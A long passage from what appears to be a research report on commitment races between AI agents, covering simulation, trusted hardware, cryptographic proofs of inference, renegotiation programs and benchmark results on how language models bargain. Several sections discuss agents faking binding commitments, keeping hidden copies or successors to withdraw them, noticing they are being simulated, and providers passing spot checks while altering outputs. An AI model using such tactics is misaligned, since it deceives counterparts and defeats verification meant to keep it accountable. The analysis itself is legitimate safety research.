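3. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the price of simulation halves, the AI defects half as often, but Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive and Alice walks away.

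The ten-unit example has a similar equilibrium. Suppose A either demands 8 or claims 5, while B either claims 5 without looking or gives up c to learn A's claim and adapts to it. In equilibrium, A demands 8 with probability c/(2 + d), and B claims 5 without looking with probability 3/(8 + d). The second probability equals the break-even refusal rate for a demand of 8, because claiming 5 without looking in effect refuses that demand.

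With d = 0 and c = 0.2, A demands 8 in 10% of encounters, B simulates in 62.5%, and they clash in just under 4%. If c falls to 0.02, A demands 8 only 1% of the time and they clash a tenth as often, but B simulates no more often. There is also an equilibrium in which the players split the units evenly and neither simulates.

A player can end up worse off when simulating its opponent is free or subsidised. Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone pays a player to simulate its opponent in Chicken, the only equilibrium left is the one that favours the opponent. In another of their games, the simulator normally gets 2 and the other player gets 1. When simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the other player commits to a different move and the simulator can get only 1. So an agent that wants to commit first has a reason to make itself easy to simulate, though its counterpart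 may have a reason not to simulate it.

The results also depend on whether simulation can predict random choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, considered simulation that reveals only the probabilities of those choices. In their version of the investment example, a successful deal earns each side $20,000. The investor prefers to invest as long as the AI cooperates at least 83% of the time, so the AI's owner has no reason to make it more reliable than that. At 83%, however, the investor can't recover the cost of the simulation, so the investor doesn't simulate and the deal falls through. Simulation becomes useful again if the investor can secretly choose a safer, less profitable investment. The owner then has to keep the AI about 88% reliable, or the investor will switch to the safer option.

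Graded rejection, by contrast, works only if the other side can't predict the random choice. Suppose B accepts a demand for 6 units with probability about 5/6. If A can predict each decision, A will demand 6 whenever B is going to accept and 5 otherwise, for an average of about 5.8, so B's policy no longer removes the gain from unfair demands. B therefore needs A to be able to verify the odds but not predict the outcome.

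Simulation also has practical limits, several of which the 2023 paper acknowledges. The other side may be unwilling to reveal its source code, or may supply fake code or change the code afterwards. The method also fails if the simulated agent can tell it is in a simulation, which may become easier as agents grow more capable.

### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can help show that the program B examined is the one running. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the machine's other software can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how a remote party can check one. When the software starts, the hardware measures what it has loaded and signs the result, using a chain of keys that leads back to the manufacturer. The remote party checks reports from both the main processor and the graphics chip before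 trusting the system.

Confidential inference adds little overhead to running a model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that it reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead below 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

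But the survey also warns that designers build these environments to resist attacks by software, not by someone with physical access to the machine. A customer renting a computer may trust its owner not to tamper with the chips, but in a commitment race the owner may be the party with the most to gain from tampering. Moving the machine to a neutral site would help if both sides could agree on one.

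*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this approach also relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Even a genuine report shows only which software is running. B must still work out what that software will do, and the report can't rule out that another copy of A, on a different machine, has authority to overrule the one B is dealing with.

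### Cryptographic proofs

A model's owner can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an output. The owner first publishes a short code that commits them to specific weights without revealing those weights. Each proof shows that those weights turned a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days (a token is a word or part of a word). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Comparing the two exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as running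 the same model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove outputs from a much larger model without revealing the weights. According to Song, proving takes 71–93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to process the same text. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a similar range of 70–95. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one chip, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each. At that rate, a full batch takes almost four minutes.

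Spot checks are faster still. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals a small part of the computation for checking, and compares it with zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation.

| | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
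| Sable | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB |
| Spot check | 7 billion parameters | about 6 ms | 12 ms | 3.4 MB |

Spot checks are better at catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model than at verifying a demand. Song's system checks random samples of the computation and the generated text. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass, but changing a single token can turn a demand for 5 into a demand for 8.

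Full proofs have a different gap, since both Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In one of Solberg's tests, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore little evidence of a commitment unless A also uses that version to bargain. Sable also leaks information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

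These systems could still support a limited kind of commitment. A could prove to B what A's model outputs when told that B has refused the demand. B would learn much the same thing as it would by simulating the model, but A wouldn't have to share the weights. However, each proof covers only one input, and the model's input may be different when B actually refuses. The proof also doesn't show that A will let this model make the decision.

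If A hands the decision to a successor, B may also want to know how A trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Fixing the weights takes 124–142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the largest model, and the proof for a 512-token check then takes about two minutes. These proofs could support A's claim about how it made this successor, but they wouldn't show that A hadn't made another one.

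### Checking afterwards

The parties don't always need to understand each other's decision-making. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. A court or the risk of a damaged reputation could enforce these commitments. They require much less transparency than delegating to a representative with altered goals, because delegation requires the other side to verify what drives the representative's choices.

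B has to verify the penalty in advance. If both sides demand 8 in the ten-unit example and clash, a player who could still back down to 2 would gain 2 + d by doing so. To hold that player to the demand, the penalty for backing down must be larger than 2 when d = 0 and larger than 12 when d = 10. An outside enforcer therefore needs more power when a clash would do more damage, and AI systems strong enough to fight over a very large resource might not face any enforcer that powerful. B also can't tell from watching what happens what A would have done without the agreement.

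### When verification takes too long

Even perfect verification can come too late to prevent incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's, and end up demanding 120% between them. By the time each can verify the other's commitment, it can no longer change its own to accommodate it.

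The danger that two AIs will both lock in their demands depends on how long verification takes compared with how quickly they act. Suppose each AI picks a random moment within a fixed period and locks in its demand at that moment, unless it has already verified that the other has locked in. If verification takes a fraction x of the period, both lock in with probability 1 − (1 − x)².

| Verification time as a share of the period | Chance that both lock in |
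|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

Producing and checking a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens takes just under two minutes in total. If that were all the AIs had to verify and they acted within the same hour, both would commit about 6% of the time. If they acted within the same two minutes, both would commit more than 99% of the time. Faster proofs wouldn't help if the agents' decisions sped up just as much, and a race gives agents a reason to decide sooner.

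An agent that expects this delay to be long may hold back, especially when a clash would be very destructive. For a demand of 60%, or 6 of the ten units, committing is better than waiting only if the chance that the other side has already committed unseen is below 1/(5 + d), which is 20% when d = 0 and about 7% when d = 10. The CLR's case is most dangerous when the agents underestimate the delay or expect the other to act later than it does.

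Lowering the price of verification isn't enough, because even a free check may take longer than the gap between two decisions, in which case the agents are still in effect choosing simultaneously. In Várdy's model, even a tiny price can remove the first mover's advantage, but a few cents is unlikely to stop an agent from checking when the stakes are high.

### Refusing to look

B may not want to see A's commitment, since B could defeat it by refusing to look. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave the example of a blindfolded driver, and argued that if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the steering wheel. The commenter also suggested that a blindfolded driver could carry a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. With the scanner, the driver could still avoid some crashes without learning whether the other driver had a steering wheel.

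Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner would lose to one with only a blindfold, because the scanner lets its driver adapt. If each driver expects the other to adapt, both may choose the plain blindfold and crash. The commenter answered that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it. Kokotajlo's broader point was that refusing to look is another move in the race, because it blocks information in only one direction. If agent B refuses to look, agent A can still see that, so B is committing to act on its prior beliefs in the hope that A will adapt.

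In the ten-unit example, a blindfolded B that claims 5 has in effect committed to the fair share. This protects B from a best-responder that knows about the blindfold, as it did for Poulsen and Roos's participants. But if A is also blindfolded and claims 8 because it expects B to give way, they clash. Blindfolds remove the advantage of showing the other side a commitment, but they don't make the two sides' expectations compatible.

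B also has to prove that it isn't looking at A's demand, which may be harder than proving that it has looked. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest using trusted hardware to let AI agents commit to forgetting information or to not taking in future observations. The hardware could delete what an agent has learned and show others which program did so. But they note that an agent could keep a hidden copy unless the technology prevents it, and that attackers have extracted secrets from trusted hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns. B's commitment not to look fails if one copy of B has seen A's demand and can pass on a single bit of information, such as "give way".

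### Testing whether verification supports a race

The most useful experiment would test the whole verification process at once. One team would give an agent a demand that appears binding, while secretly keeping a way to withdraw it, such as a second copy of the agent, a successor, or control of the physical machine. Another team's agent would have to decide whether the commitment was real. The test should also include genuine commitments, because otherwise an agent could pass by rejecting everything.

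Verification would have to meet the observation thresholds. For a demand of 8 with d = 0, the other agent has to recognise more than 63% of real commitments in time to respond, and the figure is higher for smaller demands or costlier clashes. If verification can't reach the threshold, agents that otherwise expect an even split have little reason to race. If agents also accept many fake commitments, bluffing becomes profitable and recipients have more reason to doubt real ones.

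Researchers should also time verification from the moment one agent commits to the moment the other can act on the result, including any inspection of hardware or search for copies. They could compare this delay with the time between the two agents' decisions, and vary it to see whether agents that know about it wait for the result. They should measure the price of verification as a share of what the agents are bargaining over.

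Finally, the tests should run in both directions between agents from different developers, with secret weights and different hardware. Two copies of one open model are the easiest case. If only one agent can prove its commitments, it may lead without a race. A race is most likely when both agents can prove their commitments reliably, but neither can do so before the other has acted.

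## Whether a commitment can stay open to revision and keep its force

Agents that have to commit before they can check one another's commitments would do less harm if they could correct their mistakes later. But a commitment influences the other side only if that side expects it to hold. If an agent leaves itself a way to back down, its counterpart has a reason to make it back down.

### Demands with an exception

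The simplest way to allow for correction is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other side has committed to. A could commit to demanding six of the ten units unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment, in which case A takes what is left. This seems to solve the Center on Long-Term Risk's case of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing the other's. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains that A might leave the exception out because B, if it can see the exception, can exploit it by committing to a high demand.

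In the ten-unit example, if A gives way to any incompatible commitment, B should commit to nearly 10. A would have done better to commit to 5 with no exception.

The same reasoning can cause a clash even when each side's program can read the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which takes place only if they choose the same slot.

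| | 2 chooses slot 1 | 2 chooses slot 2 | 2 chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each assistant can submit either a stubborn program, which always chooses its favourite slot, or a flexible one, which does the same unless the other program is stubborn. A stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one. A flexible program gets 1 against a stubborn one, but two flexible programs clash because neither is stubborn. The stubborn program is therefore the better choice for an assistant that thinks the other program is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both assistants think so, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

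Conditional commitments work better in the prisoner's dilemma than in bargaining, where the players disagree about which outcome they want to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself removes the gain from cheating. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this works because the players agree on the outcome they want.

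A could limit its exception by withdrawing only if B's commitment leaves A at least 5. That amounts to committing to a fair share, and it prevents clashes only if B agrees about what is fair. Or A could apply graded rejection to the exception and withdraw only some of the time. This protects the exception from exploitation only because A sometimes refuses to withdraw, and each refusal results in a clash.

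### Revising the starting point

Some early commitments are mistakes because the agent hadn't thought of something, such as an attitude to fairness its counterpart might have. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, proposes a way to correct such mistakes without giving in to every threat. When an open-minded updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then follows the policy that would have been best from that starting point. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.

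In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but can foresee her policy. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

1. At first Alice is aware only of normal predictors, who swerve if they foresee that she will hold. Her best policy is to hold whatever she sees, which should get her 0.
2. The predictor holds. Alice now realises that some predictors may be "crazy" and hold regardless of her policy.
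3. Alice considers what probability, p, she should have given to meeting a crazy predictor before the game began. Always holding would have had an expected payoff of −10p, while swerving whenever the predictor holds would have yielded −1.
4. Alice swerves if p is above 10% and holds if it is lower.

If p is 5%, Alice holds and risks a crash, because a policy of holding makes normal predictors swerve. If p is 50%, she swerves. A best-responder would swerve in either case, because it can see the predictor holding.

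Normal predictors can exploit this. If they foresee that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, they will hold, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would allow this kind of exploitation. But if p is 50%, that version's expected payoff is −5 instead of −1. They show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy from its revised starting point and avoid exploitation, and they think following the best policy matters more.

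Kokotajlo objected that agents could then race to influence one another's starting points. An agent could commit to a strange and aggressive strategy that others hadn't imagined. The others would conclude that they should have allowed for it from the start, and that the best policy would have been to give in. In the example, the aggressor only has to raise Alice's estimate of p above 10%.

One reply is that a fully aware Alice would also have swerved, so others can exploit her only by making her aware of something she would have wanted to know. This defends Alice's choice well but doesn't remove the aggressor's incentive. Kokotajlo did find it plausible that an agent's starting point is harder to influence than its current beliefs, since seeing behaviour the agent had already allowed for wouldn't change its starting point. He also thought the proposal probably improved on simple best-responding.

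Higher stakes make the aggressor's task easier. In the ten-unit example, suppose a fraction p of counterparts commit to 8 regardless of A's policy, and the rest demand 8 only if they foresee that A will give in. An open-minded A should give in once p exceeds 60% when d = 0, or 20% when d = 10. The same thresholds apply to a player judging whether a reported commitment is real.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* grants that open-mindedness would correct a commitment that causes conflict only because an agent had overlooked an impartial way to divide the resource. But it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection that two updateless agents are still in effect playing Chicken simultaneously, since they may still disagree about who will swerve after revising their starting points.

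An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent could therefore give up its ability to correct mistakes for the same reason it commits early.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal gives agents a limited time to withdraw a commitment. In its analogy, the discarded steering wheel is a boomerang that comes back once, so the driver can catch it. The protocol requires a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, to record when each agent commits.

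1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which it reveals afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep the decision secret.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

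Suppose A commits to 8, and B commits to 8 a second later without seeing A's commitment. B can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment", but A can't make its decision depend on B's. If A keeps its commitment, B withdraws and gets 2 instead of losing d.

A further rule allows for better deals. In the protocol's example, Alice gains 10 if she holds and Bob swerves, while Bob loses 20. Bob offers to stop, admit defeat and pay Alice 1 if she withdraws. That leaves Alice with 11 and Bob with −1.

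The protocol is meant to confine the race to the initial commitments, but it makes that race safer and therefore more attractive. If both players commit to 8 and each is equally likely to be first, each gets 5 on average. Each then does better by committing whatever the other does, getting 8 instead of 5 if the other waits, and an average of 5 instead of 2 if the other commits. So both should commit every time. They no longer clash, but the first gets 6 units more than the second, so both have a reason to spend resources on speed. If the second will accept any demand, the first should also demand nearly all 10 units.

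Nothing forces the second player to withdraw, either. B might keep its demand because it hopes A will back down, or because it wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also commit outside the shared system, or get around the secrecy rule by announcing a decision publicly and paying an intermediary to seal and submit it. Because the protocol depends on clock time, it doesn't help agents that influence each other only through prediction.

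### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents could instead keep their demands and change what happens when those demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play a game and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have.

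DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to open-source games by using renegotiation programs. Each one contains a default program, which bargains as its owner would have done anyway. A's renegotiation program works like this:

```
if B's program is not a renegotiation program:
    follow A's default program
else:
    work out what the two default programs would do
    if A and B propose the same improvement on that outcome:
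        carry out A's part of the improvement
    else:
        carry out A's part of the original outcome
```

In the meeting example, suppose both default programs are stubborn, so one chooses slot 1 and the other slot 2. Without renegotiation, both assistants get 0. If both propose slot 3 as the improvement, each gets 1. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, each assistant keeps its original demand.

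But the assistants might propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes. Assistant 1 could accept any improvement that gives assistant 2 no more than 1, and assistant 2 could set the same limit on assistant 1's payoff. If payoffs can vary continuously, the best outcome acceptable to both gives each 1. Assistant 1's set also includes its favourite outcome, so it can still get 3 if assistant 2 accepts it.

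The limit of 1 is what an assistant would get by conceding completely. An assistant that clashes and then renegotiates to this fallback does no better than if it had conceded, so the offer to renegotiate gives it no reason to prefer a clash. If assistant 1 also accepted outcomes that gave assistant 2 more, assistant 2 would have a reason to reject assistant 1's favourite outcome and hold out for more.

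DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents never expect to lose by adding such a fallback to their programs. If they all add it, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni describes this as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the ten-unit example, each agent is guaranteed at least 2 units if nobody can demand more than 8. If agents can demand all 10, the guarantee falls to 0, but they still avoid losing d.

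This is also the strongest guarantee the argument supports, because agents with some beliefs would have no reason to offer anything better. If both agents demand 8 of the 10 units and fall back to 2 each, they waste 6.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires agents to be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A counterpart must treat a renegotiation program no worse than it would treat the default program alone, and it must not respond to the fallback by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni defends this assumption by arguing that A can make the fallback conditional, so that B loses it if B bargains harder because of it.

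However, the published algorithm doesn't include this condition. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that it offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but says the fix still needs checking. Agents may also respond to cruder information than each other's exact programs. For instance, an agent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against anyone known to be willing to renegotiate.

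Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Clippy couldn't easily check this about Friendly. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that all the agents know each other's payoffs.

The most important assumption for a commitment race may be that agents submit their programs simultaneously and independently. In a race, an agent may instead publish its commitment first to influence the other agent's. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous choice, but he wants to check this more precisely because the order of commitments changes the incentives.

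Finally, the theorem shows only that agents don't expect to lose by adding the fallback. To conclude that agents will add it, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that otherwise indifferent agents choose to accept more outcomes.

### How a cheaper clash can encourage commitment

Renegotiation doesn't remove the first-mover advantage. In the ten-unit example, A still gets 8 if it commits while B waits. The fallback may even strengthen the incentive to commit. If both can rely on a fallback of 2, B gets 2 when A commits, whether B commits or waits. If A waits, B gains 3 by committing. So committing is never worse for B than waiting, and it is better when A waits.

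The table compares two expected payoffs for each player, one if the fallback doesn't affect how often they commit and one in the new symmetric equilibrium, where both always commit.

| h = 8 | No fallback | Fallback of 2, same behaviour | Fallback of 2, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2 |
| d = 10 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 2 |

The improvement is safe only if the agents' demands stay the same. If they adjust their demands to take advantage of it, both can end up worse off than with no fallback. A penalty for committing early reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With k = 1 and the fallback, each player commits two-thirds of the time and expects 3 units, compared with 4.6 units if d = 10 and there is no fallback. The fallback could still be worthwhile if a real conflict would harm others, because it prevents that conflict.

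DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if their agreement doesn't lead the other side to demand more, and considers two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part.
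- **Foreknowledge independence** means that it makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

An agent could demand 60% from every counterpart, whether or not the counterpart takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't. That agent would satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The same is true of the players in the last column of the table, who demand 8 from every counterpart but, with d = 10, would have committed only 20% of the time if they had expected no fallback. If one of them meets a counterpart that has committed to 8 and won't renegotiate, both lose 10. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to satisfy the stricter condition.

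### Which games allow safe improvements

Some safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem by preserving the game's incentives. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who agree to play a token game first and commit to act in the real game according to its result. The token game's moves have no other effect. If the token game has the same structure as the original game and better payoffs, the players have no obvious reason to play it differently.

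In the example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic claim. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2. The token game changes every payoff v to 0.6v + 2. That formula turns −10 into −4, but the payoff table gives −5.5.

The table's figure appears to be a mistake, but a clash is less harmful either way. The extra value comes from options the countries would normally never use, such as letting one of them control the whole seaway.

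Not every game has such unused value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study games in which players can also destroy some of their own payoff, pay one another or make deals with outsiders. With payments between players, a token game can improve any game in which ordinary play never achieves the highest possible total payoff. If ordinary play sometimes achieves it, an improvement requires that some player get the same payoff every time, and that this payoff be the best or worst of several the player could get.

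The ten-unit example fails this test. Every outcome except a clash gives the highest total, 10, but one player's share may be 2, 5 or 8. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's symmetric version of Chicken fails for a similar reason.

An outside bettor can solve this problem. With h = 8 and d = 10, it would work as follows:

1. The players agree to divide all 10 units peacefully and to use a token game to determine their final payoffs.
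2. If their token demands clash, they pay the bettor 30 units in total, which leaves each with −10, as in a real clash.
3. In the mixed equilibrium they clash 4% of the time, so the right to this payment is worth 1.2 units. The bettor buys it in advance, and each player gets 0.6.
4. Each player's expected payoff rises from 4.4 to 5.

Because a clash is still as bad for the players as before, they have no new reason to commit. But this works only if they can make the payments and the bettor can't influence their play. The players also mustn't make any other commitments before selling the right to the payment, because they could raise the price of that right by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely. This last condition is hard to satisfy in a commitment race, where agents may have fixed their demands before they meet.

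Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

Their earlier paper found that if all players can credibly reveal what they would have done, a safe improvement exists whenever ordinary play could be inefficient. This result covers the ten-unit example, but the improvement may change the players' incentives, as the fallback of 2 does. Finding an improvement can also take time that agents in a race don't have. Computers can search for token games efficiently, but deciding whether players could safely improve a game by giving up some of their actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

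### The incentive result that would settle adoption

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their developers might make crude commitments that rule out renegotiation or weaken other parties' reasons to agree to it. Some methods also depend on timing. For example, an agent could give its successor a surrogate goal, a new concern meant to draw threats away from what the agent really values. DiGiovanni notes that this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent with nothing at stake in the redirected threats would set the demands.

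To show that agents would adopt these improvements unprompted, a theorem would have to cover agents that commit in sequence and can't perfectly verify what the others would have done. It would have to show that each agent strictly prefers to offer a fallback, even if some counterparts refuse to renegotiate or bargain harder against agents willing to do so. It would also have to show that expecting a fallback doesn't lead agents to demand more. If they did demand more, they might all adopt the fallback and still end up with 2 units each.

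The ten-unit example suggests where such a theorem could fail. Suppose A commits to 8 and B sees this before choosing. With d = 10 and no fallback, B gets 2 by yielding and −10 by clashing, so B yields and A gets 8. With a fallback of 2, B also gets 2 by clashing, which would reduce A's payoff to 2. So A has a reason to refuse the fallback if it is confident that B will see its commitment. A fallback slightly worse for B than yielding would give B a reason to yield again, but A must still believe that B will respond to such a small difference. If agents with reasonable beliefs would refuse every fallback for this reason, that would be a decisive counterexample to the theorem.

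Experiments could test both parts of the result. Researchers could offer agents a fallback without recommending it and record whether they accept. They could then compare the agents' demands when a fallback is available, when none is, and when the agents expect one but the counterpart refuses to take part. An agent that accepts the fallback but raises its demands has made clashes less damaging but more likely.

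## What trained agents demand and how they use commitment devices

A commitment race also needs agents that make high demands, give way to others' demands, and bind themselves when they can. Researchers have tested parts of this behaviour, mostly in large language models, which read a description of a game and reply with a move. The rest of the evidence comes from reinforcement learners, which play a game many times and shift towards whatever earns more reward.

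### How much models ask for

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. One was a demand game over 100 tokens, like the ten-unit example with d = 0. The prompt gave the rules and the history of earlier rounds, without a framing story.

When models played one another, their average demands were mostly between 32% and 51% of the total. Anthropic's models demanded 32–41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40–50%.

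This is some evidence of a shared standard, but averages don't show how often claims clashed. A model that claims 2 of 10 units in half its rounds and 8 in the rest also averages 5. Modest claims have drawbacks too. If two models each claim 3.5 units, 3 go unclaimed, and a best-responder that expects the other to claim 3.5 should claim 6.5. The tokens were also worth the same to both players, which makes an even split the obvious answer.

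In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues studied reinforcement learners in games with several efficient outcomes, where the players disagreed about which was best. Standard methods for training agents to cooperate could fail when the agents had learned different notions of fairness. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated more, but some failures remained, because an agent that adapts more readily to others is also easier to exploit. The experiment found that training alone can create disagreement about the fair division, which is the second link in the race.

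Language models can clash even when they share a disposition. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios that each present a two-player game as a realistic dilemma, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. The researchers had each model choose separately for each side and then combined the two answers, so most results show a model playing against itself.

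In 141 of the scenarios, both sides wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one, as in the meeting example without its third slot. Two copies of the same model chose the same option only 47% of the time on average, slightly less often than coin flips would. The rate was 40% for GPT-5.2 and 23% for GPT-5 Nano. Pairing answers from different models raised the average by 6 percentage points, and by more than 20 points for those two. Cobben and colleagues explain that mixing models disrupts a pattern in which both copies insist on their own preferred option. Agents that think alike can therefore still make incompatible demands if they both tend to insist on their own preference.

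### Whether models give way

In Affonso's experiment, 20 of the 25 language models played Chicken cautiously, choosing the risky option, to hold, in fewer than 9% of rounds. This doesn't necessarily show restraint, because holding is also rare in equilibrium when a crash is bad enough. With the payoffs in the first Chicken table, each driver holds only 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. But a counterpart that can bind itself to hold can easily exploit a model that nearly always swerves.

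Cobben and colleagues found larger differences between models in their 379 Chicken scenarios. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model, playing itself | Both swerve | Only one holds | Crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of 15 models | 77% | 13% | 10% |

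The researchers also found that, in the written reasoning of four models, preventing a catastrophe came up more often in Chicken than in any other game. This suggests that the severity of a crash influences what models do, as the theory predicts. Pairing bold models with cautious ones also avoids some crashes. Qwen3 8B reached the best total payoff 19 percentage points more often with other models than with itself, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 8 points less often.

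In these scenarios, the two sides chose without seeing each other's move. The results therefore show how willing models are to take risks, but not whether a model would accept 2 units from a counterpart that had already bound itself to claim 8. The answer to that question determines whether a side gains by committing first.

A less direct approach is to ask whether developers have built best-responders, as Kokotajlo feared. Affonso's cooperation games give some evidence. They include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which models played for ten rounds, knowing which round was the last. A player who cares only about its own payoff may cooperate early to avoid punishment, but has no such reason in round 10.

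| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperates | Cooperates after the other defects | Cooperates in round 9 | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behave like best-responders that plan ahead. They reward cooperation while doing so can still benefit them, then stop. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates at all. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates in round 10, the last round, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff. Affonso thinks it may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply the usual reasoning about how such games end. But that reasoning is easy in the last round, since the model only has to notice that no rounds remain.

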